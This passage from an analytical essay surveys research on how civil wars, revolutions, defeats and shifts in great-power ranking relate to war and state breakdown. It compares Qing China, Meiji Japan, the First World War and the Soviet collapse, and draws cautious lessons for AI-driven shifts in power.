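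Gleditsch and colleagues found that a civil war raised the chance of a dispute between states by 50 to 80 per cent, about as much as joint democracy lowered it. Poor relations between neighbours might cause both civil wars and disputes, but the link remained after they allowed for distance, relative strength, alliances, trade and whether both states were democracies. It also remained when they compared each pair of states only with itself in other years, so permanent features of a region could not explain it.

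States with civil wars were more likely both to start disputes and to be the target of them. The first result is what diversionary theory predicts, and the second could mean that rivals were attacking a weakened country. To find out, the researchers read accounts of 431 cases in which a dispute coincided with a civil war. Among states involved from the first day, 156 cases were about the civil war itself:

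- In 49, an outside state used force to help the rebels, as Libya did in Chad.
- In 78, the government fighting the civil war attacked rebels or their hosts across the border, or a neighbour tried to deter such an attack. Myanmar's army, for instance, chased Karen rebels into Thailand and sometimes clashed with Thai troops.
- In 29, the fighting spilled over by accident or a neighbour tried to keep it out. Tanzania fortified its border with Burundi in 2000 to stop refugees and rebels from crossing.

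These cases account for the whole increase. The pairs with a civil war had 286 new disputes, roughly 150 more than the 140 or so expected at the normal rate.

In another 150 cases the dispute was about something else, such as an old claim to territory. Any of these could have been a diversion or an attack on a weakened rival, but they were no more common than disputes in years without a civil war. Many were probably coincidences. The 1958 crisis over Taiwan, for example, is in this group only because China was also fighting a revolt in Tibet. Gleditsch and colleagues accept that some leaders may have used disputes as a distraction. If so, civil wars must have prevented about as many other disputes, perhaps because governments were too busy to start them.

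After accounting for civil war, they found no increase in disputes when a government was changing its form or had collapsed. This is evidence against the claim by political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder that countries moving towards democracy are especially likely to go to war. A state that loses control without much fighting may therefore be less dangerous to its neighbours than one with a civil war.

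Most of the disputes were small. The Correlates of War Project lists more than 2,000 since 1816, over twenty times the number of interstate wars. The link with civil war was just as clear for disputes in which people died, but this does not show that a civil war doubles the risk of a major war.

### Revolutions

According to Colgan and Weeks (2015), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, researchers generally agree that countries that have recently had a revolution are more likely to get into military conflicts, but disagree about why.

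Stephen Walt's *Revolution and War* (1996) argues that a revolution makes it hard for everyone to judge the danger they face. Neighbours worry that the revolution will spread but expect the new government to be easy to overthrow. The revolutionaries expect a foreign attack but hope for uprisings abroad that would protect them. Each side can exaggerate the threat from the other and its own chance of removing it. After Iran's revolution in 1979, its new leaders purged the army and called on Iraqis to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq, which had an old border dispute with Iran, invaded in September 1980, expecting a quick victory. The war lasted eight years and killed hundreds of thousands of people.

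Jeff Colgan puts more weight on who comes to power. His *Domestic Revolutionary Leaders and International Conflict* (2013) argues that revolutions favour ambitious people willing to take large risks, since cautious people rarely try to overthrow a government. Colgan and Weeks add that revolutions change a country's institutions as well as its leader. A revolutionary who builds a personalist dictatorship has nobody left to restrain him, the condition Weeks had already found dangerous.

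Both explanations could be right. *Revolutionary Pathways* (Colgan and Lucas, 2017) separates the effects of the revolution from those of the leader it brings to power. Other governments should become less confused about a new regime over time, but an aggressive leader can remain dangerous for as long as he rules. Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in 1969, and his army was still fighting in Chad in 1987.

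Revolutions don't always lead to war. The revolutions in Mexico and Turkey, two of Walt's cases, did not cause a major war, and most of the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe caused no war at all. Neighbours that regard a new government as friendly have less reason to attack it. If AI helped cause a revolution in a major power, the risk of war would depend on who took over and whether rival governments felt threatened.

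### What defeat does to governments and states

War can also bring down the governments that fight it. *War and the Fate of Regimes* (Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller 1992) examined every state that took part in an international war between 1816 and 1975. It found that a regime's chance of being violently overthrown by its own people depended on whether it had started the war, whether it was defeated, and how heavy its losses were. Defeat and heavy losses both made overthrow more likely.

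Some of this link may arise because weak regimes are more likely both to lose wars and to fall anyway. The study leaves out regimes that a foreign enemy removed, such as Nazi Germany's, so it provides little evidence about what happens after a conquest.

The fall of a regime and domestic breakdown can happen separately or together. After Prussia captured Napoleon III in September 1870, politicians in Paris declared a republic within two days, and the state kept working and continued the war. France came closer to domestic breakdown the following March, when rebels took over Paris and held it for two months as the Paris Commune. In Iraq, rebels took control of most provinces after Saddam Hussein's defeat in Kuwait in 1991, but he recaptured nearly all of them and ruled for another twelve years. In Russia, both the regime and the state collapsed in 1917.

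Foreign occupation can also destabilise a country. Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work* reports that more than 40 per cent of states where outsiders replaced the regime had a civil war within ten years. Outsiders often intervene in countries that are already unstable, so some of these wars might have happened anyway. After a Romanian invasion removed Hungary's communist government in 1919, its successor killed about 5,000 people in a campaign against suspected communists.

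A state can also cause a civil war in a rival country without fighting that country directly. Gleditsch and colleagues doubt that the Revolutionary United Front could have started its war in Sierra Leone without help from Liberia. Liberia's army never attacked Sierra Leone, so a researcher who looked only at disputes between the two states would miss the connection. Supporting rebels is cheaper than invading and easier to deny. Sudan and Uganda, for example, each backed rebels against the other.

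A nuclear power is more likely to lose a limited war than to be conquered, and a state can survive a limited defeat. If China failed to take Taiwan, for instance, senior officials might replace the leader, but the ministries and police could keep working. The United States lost the Vietnam War and had serious unrest during it, but never came close to domestic breakdown.

### When the ranking of the great powers changes

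A change in the ranking of the great powers might also destabilize many countries at once. *Aftershocks* (Gunitsky, 2017) argues that the sudden rise or decline of a great power sets off a wave of regime changes in other countries. It identifies four of these "hegemonic shocks" in the twentieth century: the First World War, the Great Depression, the Second World War and the Soviet collapse. Democracy spread after 1918 and 1991, fascism in the 1930s, and both communism and democracy after 1945.

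The waves spread in three ways. A victorious power can impose its own system by force, as the Soviet Union did in eastern Europe after 1945. It can offer aid and trade to governments that adopt its system, as the United States did through the Marshall Plan. Other countries may also copy the winner because its success makes its system look better than the loser's. After 1918, many new democracies followed the American example, although the United States did little to promote it.

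Gunitsky's *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) tested the theory statistically and found that shifts in power among the leading states helped explain waves of democracy, fascism and communism, even after accounting for domestic conditions and the influence of neighbours. But waves can also spread without a shift in power. His *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective* (2018) identifies thirteen democratic waves, including some that came from changes among the great powers and others that spread across borders, such as the revolutions of 1848 and the Arab uprisings of 2011.

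Many of the new democracies didn't last. Gunitsky compares them to a stock market bubble. For a short time, foreign pressure and enthusiasm lead countries to democratize even if they are poor, divided or have no experience of democracy. When the pressure weakens, the old problems return and some of the new governments fail. A shift in power could therefore cause instability twice, first when the old regimes fall and again some years later.

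The Soviet case is the hardest to fit into the theory. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019), a debate on the book, the political scientist Kyle Lascurettes notes that the Soviet Union still ranked above the United States in the mid-1980s on the power index Gunitsky uses. Its steepest fall came between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments in eastern Europe had begun to collapse. Regime changes may therefore have caused the fall in Soviet power as much as they resulted from it. Gunitsky replies that reforms inside the Soviet Union may well have caused the shock, but that it affected other countries in similar ways to earlier shocks.

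Gunitsky's theory gives only limited support to the idea of a combined crisis of domestic breakdown and war. The shifts in power of 1918 and 1945 resulted from great-power wars. The Depression and the Soviet collapse are closer to a shift in power caused by AI, because neither began with a great-power war. Gunitsky also studied countries that were not great powers, and many of them changed regimes without domestic breakdown.

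AI might cause such a shock if it made one country's success sudden and obvious. Gunitsky says that if China's gradual rise became sudden, more countries might abandon democracy for stronger central rule. Lascurettes observes that Germany's recovery in the 1930s impressed other countries although Germany never became as powerful as the United States. Other governments might likewise copy China or the United States because they believed that country had won the AI race. David Edelstein, another reviewer, doubts that people can recognise a hegemonic shock until it is over.

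The countries most exposed to a shock are often those that depend on a great power. The United States had supported Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo), as an ally against communism, but it cut most of its aid after the Cold War. His state was already falling apart when perpetrators of the 1994 Rwandan genocide fled to camps across the border and launched raids from there. Rwanda invaded in 1996 alongside Congolese rebels, and Mobutu fled the next year. A second war began in 1998 and drew in at least six other African states. War and domestic breakdown reinforced each other in the country. The end of the Cold War contributed, but the wars might not have happened without the Rwandan genocide.

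### Which links apply to the great powers

The links between war and domestic breakdown are best supported for countries like Congo, which was poor and had a weak army and rebels who could shelter on both sides of its borders. The evidence that civil wars lead to disputes with other states comes largely from such countries. Revolutions and defeats have also affected great powers, so there is reasonable support for expecting a revolutionary government to be more aggressive, or one that loses a war to fall. The evidence for diversionary war is weak for every kind of state, and weakest for democracies whose leaders can retire safely.

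Civil war in the United States or China would probably attract less foreign intervention than civil war in Congo did. Few governments would openly send troops to fight in a nuclear-armed state, though they might give rebels money or spread propaganda. If nobody knew who controlled the nuclear weapons, a rival might keep its distance or try to destroy the weapons before someone used them.

The closest example is China in 1969, when severe disorder at home coincided with fighting between two nuclear powers. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign against supposed enemies inside the Communist Party, rival factions had fought in many cities and the army had taken over much of the administration. In March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island, and the clashes that followed killed dozens of soldiers. Historians disagree about whether Mao wanted to unite the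 country or deter a Soviet attack. Soviet officials discussed bombing China's nuclear sites, but the two governments opened talks that autumn, and the fighting stopped well short of a full war.

AI could still lead a great power into both domestic breakdown and war by separate routes, for example if job losses divided the country just as a rival's progress alarmed its generals. Evidence that civil wars spread or that defeated governments fall wouldn't be a reason to think either route is more likely.

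## Three historical cases: Qing China and Meiji Japan, the First World War, and the Soviet collapse

Great powers rarely break down, so studies that count conflicts contain few examples. Three episodes give more detail: the forced opening of China and Japan after 1839, the First World War, and the end of the Soviet Union. In each, foreign pressure overlapped with trouble at home, but the order of events and the results differed.

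### China's defeats and civil wars

In 1820 China had the world's largest economy, with 32.9 per cent of global output, according to *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* (Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023). Yet after the First Opium War began in 1839, when Chinese officials had destroyed British merchants' opium, a small British force defeated China within three years. British steamships could go up rivers against the wind and current, and China's war junks and coastal forts could not stop them. China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to foreign trade and lost control of its tariffs. Organski and Kugler measure power by national output, which would have rated China well above Britain at the time.

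More defeats followed. Russia took about 600,000 square kilometres of territory in 1858, while Britain and France were fighting China again. Japan took Taiwan in 1895.

China's internal wars killed far more people than the First Opium War, which killed or wounded perhaps 20,000 Chinese soldiers. The Taiping war of 1850–64, between the Qing dynasty and a rebel state with its own version of Christianity, killed more than 20 million people, according to Orlandi and colleagues. Many historians estimate 20 to 30 million, and some Chinese demographers more than 70 million. Orlandi and colleagues report a further population loss of 21 million from the Dungan revolts in the north-west, most of which took place between 1862 and 1877.

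Some of the causes were older than the foreign pressure. The population grew from 125 million in 1700 to more than 400 million in 1850, but farmland hardly changed in the late eighteenth century. Between 1766 and 1812, farmland per head fell by about two-fifths. Competition for government posts also increased. The pass rate for the metropolitan examination, which led to the best posts, fell from 6.4 per cent in 1737 to 3.5 per cent in 1850. The government made the problem worse by selling more than 315,000 degrees between 1820 and 1850 to raise money. Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping rebels, had failed the civil service examinations four times.

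Orlandi, Turchin and colleagues combined land, examinations and the government's deficit in a version of the political stress index. The index peaked in the 1840s. Its level in one decade helped to predict the number of civil conflicts in the next, but the number of foreign wars did not help to predict civil conflicts.

This result suggests that China's domestic strains mattered more than foreign attack, but it has several weaknesses. The test covers only 28 decades of one dynasty. The index includes spending on foreign wars and indemnities, so it isn't a purely domestic measure. Orlandi and colleagues filled gaps in the data by drawing smooth curves through the known figures. Smoothing can spread a later change back into earlier decades, which could make the index seem to rise before the conflicts did.

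Foreign pressure also worsened domestic strains. Government revenue exceeded spending until 1840. After that, China had to pay for foreign wars and indemnities, and opium imports drained it of silver. The new treaty ports drew trade away from Canton, so porters and boatmen lost work in the region where the Taiping movement began. Suppressing the rebellion cost more than 290 million taels of silver, about seven times the government's ordinary yearly revenue before the war.

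### Why Japan recovered and China did not

Japan was hardly a single state in 1853, when the United States sent warships to demand that it open its ports. The shogun, its military ruler, directly governed about 15 per cent of the country. Some 260 lords governed the rest as separate domains, with their own taxes and armies. In 1868 four of the strongest domains overthrew the shogun in the emperor's name, in a civil war that killed about 8,000 people. This period is known as the Meiji Restoration, after the emperor. The new government abolished the domains and quickly introduced a national land tax, conscription and public schools.

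Many Japanese people resisted the reforms. Some believed a rumour that the new telegraph lines carried blood to foreigners, who drank it. Some uprisings against taxes and reform drew as many as 100,000 farmers. The government often executed the leaders, but in 1877 it also cut the land tax from 3 to 2.5 per cent of the land's value. That year it defeated the Satsuma Rebellion, in which about 13,000 people died. The rebels were samurai, hereditary warriors who had lost their state incomes and the right to carry swords. Together, the civil war and this rebellion killed about 0.06 per cent of Japan's population, compared with at least 5 per cent of China's in the Taiping war.

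China's reforms were narrower than Japan's. From 1861 officials built arsenals, shipyards and language schools but left most institutions unchanged. In 1877, amid local unrest, they pulled up the country's first working railway, a 14.5-kilometre line. Opponents of railways and the telegraph warned that they would put porters and peddlers out of work.

A review of Peer Vries's *Averting a Great Divergence*, a book on the Japanese state, points out that Chinese officials such as Li Hongzhang, like Japan's rulers, wanted to develop their country.

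Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, explain the difference mainly by size. Both countries now faced strong threats from more than one direction. In their model, a government's strength fades with distance from its base, and the cost of building strength rises with its square. Suppose that stopping a threat at each of two borders takes 10 units of strength, and that strength fades by 1 unit every 100 kilometres:

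- In a country 400 kilometres across, one government in the middle needs 12 units for 10 to reach each border, at a cost of 144 (12²). Two regional governments, one at each border, need 10 units each, at a total cost of 200. A single government is cheaper.
- In a country 4,000 kilometres across, one government needs 30 units, at a cost of 900. Two regional governments still cost 200.

A foreign threat can therefore unite a small country but divide a large one. Koyama and colleagues find the same pattern in ninth-century Europe, where Viking raids helped unite England while attacks from several sides broke up the larger Carolingian empire. Distance matters less now that governments can send orders instantly, so the model gives only weak grounds for expecting a large country to split today.

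Japan also had fewer domestic strains. Its official counts of commoners stayed at around 26 million from the 1720s to the 1840s, while China's population grew rapidly. The Japanese also paid higher taxes. Sng and Moriguchi, in *Asia's Little Divergence*, suggest that China's emperors kept taxes low because they couldn't watch distant officials closely enough to stop them from exploiting taxpayers. China's government therefore had less capacity to deal with a bigger crisis.

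The two explanations fit together. Koyama and colleagues acknowledge that the Taiping war forced the dynasty to let provincial officials raise armies and collect a new tax on trade. The provinces kept much of this power after the war. When the dynasty finally adopted Japanese-style reforms in the 1900s, it also gave the provinces elected assemblies. In 1911 soldiers in Wuchang mutinied, province after province declared independence, and the last emperor abdicated in February 1912.

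By then the pressure on land and on examination candidates had eased. The stress index therefore explains the Taiping war better than the dynasty's fall, which came after the provinces had gained the means to break away from the empire.

Japan's major foreign wars came after its reforms. In 1873 some of its leaders wanted to invade Korea, partly to give discontented samurai something to do. The government refused, but in 1874 it sent a small expedition to Taiwan, partly to placate them. In 1877 it had to fight many of those samurai at home. It didn't go to war with China until 1894 or with Russia until 1904, long after the rebellions had ended, so diversionary theory fits only the Taiwan expedition. China's indemnity after the 1894–95 war helped to pay for a larger Japanese army and navy.

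### Germany's fear of Russian growth

Japan defeated Russia in 1905, and the war helped set off a revolution in Russia. Strikes and mutinies forced Tsar Nicholas II to accept an elected parliament, but most of the army stayed loyal and he kept his throne. For several years Russia was too weak to fight a major war.

Russia's recovery alarmed Germany. By 1913 the two countries had roughly equal total output, according to the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, but Russia's output per head was less than half of Germany's, and Germany made more than three times as much steel. Russia's economy was growing only slightly faster than Germany's, and the Russian army was a more urgent problem. A programme approved in 1914 would add nearly half a million men by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that could bring them to the German border sooner. This fits Debs and Monteiro's argument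 that rapid shifts in power mostly come from a decision to arm.

Railways mattered because Germany planned to defeat France before Russia had assembled its army. Every day that railways cut from Russia's mobilization made this plan less likely to work. According to The American Interest's *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (2014), Germany had to fight a short war because it lacked the economic strength for a long one, especially if Britain joined France and Russia.

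Copeland argues that German leaders chose war in July 1914 because they expected Russia to become too strong. There is good evidence that they feared this. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, said in 1912 that war was unavoidable and that it would be better to have it soon. The foreign minister later said that Moltke had urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a war before Russia finished rearming. That July the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his secretary that the future belonged to Russia.

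It is less clear that Germany planned a war among all the great powers. *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (Goertz and Levy, 2005) brings together scholars who disagree about how avoidable the war was. Levy argues that Germany would not have supported Austria-Hungary against Serbia unless its leaders believed Britain would stay out. If he is right, they were gambling on a smaller war or on Russia backing down.

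Germany had also missed better chances. The historian Paul Schroeder, another contributor, points out that Germany and Austria-Hungary could have exploited Russia's weakness in 1904–6 and 1908–9 but did not. Copeland's theory can explain this, because Russia's recovery was not yet obvious. But this explanation makes the theory depend on what leaders expected, which makes it harder to test.

The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, gave Austria-Hungary a reason to attack Serbia. Richard Ned Lebow thinks that without the assassination the danger of war might have passed, because by 1917 Germany would have been too weak to fight on two fronts. Levy replies that German leaders knew this and would have found another pretext while they still could.

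Schroeder thinks that Germany's fear of being outnumbered by 1917 was reasonable and that diplomacy could have reduced it. France and Britain could have assured Germany that they would not support a Russian attack, much as Germany had reassured Russia in a secret treaty of 1887. Such an assurance would have eased the commitment problem, although Germany might not have believed it.

Schroeder also puts much of the blame on the neglect of Austria-Hungary, Germany's only useful ally. German leaders thought they had to support it in 1914 or lose it. The great powers had often managed such problems together. Austria, Prussia and Russia had been rivals for about 150 years, yet Russia had fought either of the others only when Napoleon dragged them into his wars. But for a month after the assassination, the powers did not jointly try to contain the crisis. Schroeder argues that their leaders no longer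 saw collective action as sensible policy. On this view, the shift in power was dangerous because governments had stopped using the methods that had kept earlier rivalries peaceful.

### Whether leaders wanted war to escape trouble at home

The historian Arno Mayer attributed the First World War mainly to domestic politics. In essays from the late 1960s and in *The Persistence of the Old Regime* (1981), he argued that aristocrats and their allies across Europe felt threatened by socialism and democracy, and became willing to risk war to save their position.

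Germany, Russia and Britain all faced domestic political trouble in the years before the First World War. The Social Democrats became the largest party in Germany's parliament in 1912, with just over a third of the vote. More than a million Russian workers went on strike in the first half of 1914, and some were building barricades in St Petersburg that July. Britain faced a possible civil war over self-government for Ireland.

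However, several leaders expected war to make revolution more likely. In June 1914 Bethmann Hollweg told a Bavarian diplomat that a world war would strengthen the Social Democrats and topple many thrones. Pyotr Durnovo, a conservative former interior minister, had warned the tsar in February that a war with Germany would probably end in social revolution. Mayer's theory also does not easily explain why the crisis spread from the Balkans. Britain had one of the most serious domestic disputes but was the last of the main powers to enter the war.

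Mayer's theory works best for Austria-Hungary, whose leaders feared that Serbia would encourage the empire's South Slavs to break away. They hoped that defeating Serbia would help hold the empire together. But Serbia was a specific foreign threat to the state, so they didn't need to invent one as a distraction.

Domestic politics may also have limited the size of Germany's army. Niall Ferguson argues that Germany could have afforded a much larger one, since it spent about 4 per cent of national output on defence in 1913 while Russia spent about 5 per cent. Conservatives resisted taxes on property, the German states wanted to keep direct taxes for themselves, and some senior officers feared that a larger army would need too many middle-class officers. Germany's military decline therefore looked harder to stop than its economy alone would suggest. Copeland's account explains the decision of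 1914 better than Mayer's, but a government better able to tax its wealthy citizens might have had less reason to fear Russia.

### How the war brought revolution

The First World War killed 9 to 10 million soldiers and millions of civilians. It also brought down the governments of Russia, Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire, but only some of the states themselves collapsed.

Russia lost between 1.7 and 2.3 million soldiers, but its economy held up better than the revolution might suggest. The economic historians Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison estimate that output fell by about a fifth between 1913 and 1917, no worse than in some other countries at war. The government's problem was getting food to the cities. It printed money to pay for the war, which pushed up prices, and peasants had less reason to sell grain when there was little to buy. Overloaded railways made the shortages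 worse.

In March 1917 women in Petrograd (now St Petersburg) protested over bread, and striking factory workers joined them. Soldiers fired on the crowds at first, but within days much of the garrison had mutinied. The tsar's generals advised him to abdicate, and he did. During the 1905 revolution most of the army had stayed loyal, but by 1917 many of the experienced soldiers and officers were dead, and the garrison was full of recruits who didn't want to go to the front.

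The new government kept fighting, and the Bolsheviks, a revolutionary socialist party, overthrew it in November. They made peace with Germany in March 1918 by giving up territory where about a third of the empire's people had lived. The civil war that followed killed roughly 7 to 12 million people, mostly through disease and hunger, and output fell to less than half its pre-war level. The domestic breakdown caused by the world war also drew in troops from Britain, France, Japan and the United States.

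Russia had also been under strain before 1914. Orlandi and colleagues report that its population grew from under 5 million in 1613 to more than 60 million in 1860, faster than its supply of farmland, while its elite expanded. Reforms in the 1860s temporarily reduced the pressure. The defeats of 1905 and 1917 also fit Skocpol's view that competition with stronger states can cause revolution. But Goertz and Levy note that some scholars think the Bolshevik revolution might not have happened without the war, since an exhausted army and a discredited government gave a small party the chance to take power.

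Germany lost about 2 million soldiers, and estimates of civilian deaths linked to the Allied naval blockade range from about 420,000 to 760,000. Its home front held a year and a half longer than Russia's. When the admirals ordered a final attack on the British fleet in October 1918, with the war already lost, sailors mutinied. The revolt spread to the cities, and the Kaiser fled in November.

But most German ministries kept working, and the new Social Democratic leaders made a deal with the army to restore order. The army and volunteer units put down uprisings in Berlin and Munich in 1919. The same war led to domestic breakdown in Russia but only to a change of regime and severe unrest in Germany. Germany had an organised party ready to take over, and its new leaders ended the war at once.

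Austria-Hungary broke up along national lines. Its provinces already had politicians and local officials who could form new governments, as China's had in 1911.

### The Soviet Union's decline

The Soviet Union began to decline relative to the United States in peacetime. The CIA estimated that Soviet output was nearly 60 per cent of American output in the mid-1970s but only slightly more than half by the late 1980s. Maddison's figures are lower, at 44 per cent in 1975 and 34 per cent in 1990. Annual Soviet growth was around 5 per cent in the 1960s. By the early 1980s it had fallen to about 2 per cent according to the CIA, or under 1 per cent according to the Soviet economist Grigorii Khanin.

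The armed forces took an unusually large share of Soviet output. The CIA put it at 15 to 17 per cent for much of the period, while the American share peaked at just over 6 per cent in the 1980s. Other estimates of the Soviet share range from about 10 to 25 per cent. They vary so widely partly because the Soviet Union published false defence budgets and its prices didn't reflect what weapons cost to make.

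The gap was wider in computing. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy American computers made by IBM and drop most of their own designs. This gave them access to proven software, but they could only copy machines that already existed. By the late 1980s the Soviet Union had a few hundred thousand personal computers, while the United States had tens of millions. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, reportedly told an American journalist in 1983 that his country couldn't match modern American weapons without an economic revolution, and wondered whether that was possible without a political revolution.

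Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that such material pressures influenced Soviet foreign policy in the 1980s much more than scholars had thought. Western companies were spreading research and production across several countries, which helped them share costs and obtain the best components. The Soviet Union was largely shut out of these networks. Its isolation therefore became more expensive as technology became more complex, and Soviet leaders could expect to fall further behind. With better relations with the West, they could spend less on the military and gain access to technology.

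Brooks and Wohlforth think that Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, had no real alternative to retreat, and that his new ideas were largely a response to decline. Robert English, in his chapter for Goertz and Levy, gives more weight to Gorbachev and the reformers around him. Other Soviet leaders knew about the economic problems but did not want the same solution. Matthew Evangelista argues that events would have been completely different without Gorbachev's beliefs and skills.

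The critics better explain how far Gorbachev went. Decline gave any Soviet leader a reason to cut military spending and seek better relations with the West, but it did not require free elections or a refusal to use force in eastern Europe. A more conservative leader might have scaled back the arms race and kept the political system in place for years. The Cuban and North Korean regimes both survived severe economic crises in the 1990s, including a famine in North Korea.

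### Collapse without a great-power war

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *American Grand Strategy* (2015) attributes the outcome to the West's economic strength, which let it sustain a competition that eventually bankrupted Moscow. This is partly right, but the Soviet economy was still growing slowly in 1985, and the state's finances became much worse afterwards. The price of oil, its main export, fell by about half in 1986. Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol reduced tax revenue, and his economic reforms weakened central planning before markets could replace it. Output fell by 6 to 17 per cent in 1991, depending on the estimate.

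Political reform also gave the country's fifteen republics a way to leave. In 1990 they held competitive elections, and many of the new parliaments declared that their laws took priority over Soviet ones. In 1991 the republics withheld much of the tax revenue they owed the central government. That August a group of senior officials, including the head of the KGB and the defence minister, tried to seize power and stop the breakup. The coup failed within three days, partly because some military units refused to attack Boris Yeltsin, Russia's elected president. By the end of December the Soviet Union no longer existed. As in China, reform had created regional assemblies that helped end the central state.

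The Soviet Union's lag in computing contributed only indirectly to its collapse. The lag added to the sense of decline that made reform attractive, but nationalism, lost revenue and a divided leadership brought down the state. A government that fell behind in AI might also adopt reforms that endanger its survival more than the technological gap does.

The Soviet Union did not start a preventive war as it declined. Nuclear weapons made such a war suicidal and also made decline safer. Gorbachev could give up eastern Europe without leaving his country exposed, whereas Germany in 1914 would have felt exposed without Austria-Hungary. War also couldn't have fixed the Soviet economy. The peaceful result may also have depended on Gorbachev, since some of the officials behind the 1991 coup might have used more force to keep the empire together.

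The Soviet Union fought one major war in this period, in Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989. About 15,000 Soviet soldiers and between half a million and 2 million Afghans died. The war was expensive and unpopular, but it took a much smaller share of Soviet resources than the rivalry with the United States.

Several local wars accompanied the collapse:

- Armenians and Azerbaijanis began fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh in 1988, while the Soviet Union still existed. By 1994 some 20,000 to 30,000 people had died.
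- Estimates for Tajikistan's civil war of 1992–97 range from about 20,000 to more than 100,000 deaths.
- Russia's first war in Chechnya, from 1994 to 1996, killed tens of thousands.
- Smaller wars broke out in Georgia and Moldova.

Far more people probably died outside these wars than in them. Life expectancy for Russian men fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994, and researchers still disagree about how much of the fall was due to economic collapse, alcohol and failing health care. A breakdown can therefore be a disaster even if the great powers stay at peace.

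The collapse also left Soviet nuclear weapons in four countries. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent theirs to Russia by the end of 1996, encouraged by American money and security assurances. The Soviet military kept control of the weapons throughout the crisis. A civil war between parts of that military would have been far more dangerous.

### The cases compared

| | Qing China | Japan | Germany and Russia | Soviet Union |
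|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power shift | Fell far behind industrial states | Weak in 1853, a great power by 1905 | Russia recovering after 1905 | Losing ground to the United States from the 1970s |
| Technology | Steamships, modern guns | Imported arms, railways and industry | Railways that sped up mobilisation | Computing, with an indirect role |
| What gave way at home | Order in much of the country, then the dynasty | The shogun's government | Both monarchies, but only the Russian state | Central state |
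| External conflict | Repeated defeats | Victories over China and Russia | World war | Afghanistan, no great-power war |
| Order of events | Domestic strain, foreign defeat, civil war, collapse | Foreign threat, civil war, reform, expansion | Fear of decline, war, revolution | Decline, reform, collapse, with local wars during and after |
| Deaths | 20 million to over 70 million in the Taiping war | About 21,000 in the civil war and Satsuma Rebellion | 9–10 million soldiers in all countries, then 7–12 million people in Russia's civil war | About 15,000 Soviet soldiers in Afghanistan, and up to several hundred thousand people in later local wars |

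These three dramatic cases can show how a shift in power leads to a crisis, but not how often it does. Including Britain's peaceful acceptance of American primacy would make such shifts look much safer. The cases also aren't independent of each other. Japan's rise contributed to China's defeat in 1895 and Russia's in 1905, and the Russian revolution created the Soviet Union.

Qing China and Meiji Japan faced countries that already had decades of industrial experience, whereas the best American and Chinese AI models are only months apart. Unlike the United States and China today, neither had nuclear weapons to keep foreign armies out. Poorer states that depend on foreign AI are closer to the position China and Japan were in, though they are more likely to lose revenue and control over their economies than to face a naval attack.

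The First World War is a closer parallel for how states react to a rising rival. But German leaders could count Russian soldiers and measure railway lines. A rival's progress in AI is harder to measure, so a government today might have no clear date to fear, as Germany did with 1917. The leading rivals now also have nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and a technological rival, but its economy was closed and centrally planned. China today makes many of the world's electronic goods, and its companies can adopt foreign open-weight models. The Soviet economy was also short of workers, so computers posed little threat of mass unemployment.

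In none of these cases did a technology both change the balance of power and replace a large share of a great power's workers. Chinese porters feared railways, but population growth and defeat by foreign powers did far more damage to Qing China than labour-saving machines did. The cases are evidence about shifts in power, war and domestic breakdown, but they don't show whether AI-driven job losses would add enough strain to bring down a modern great power.
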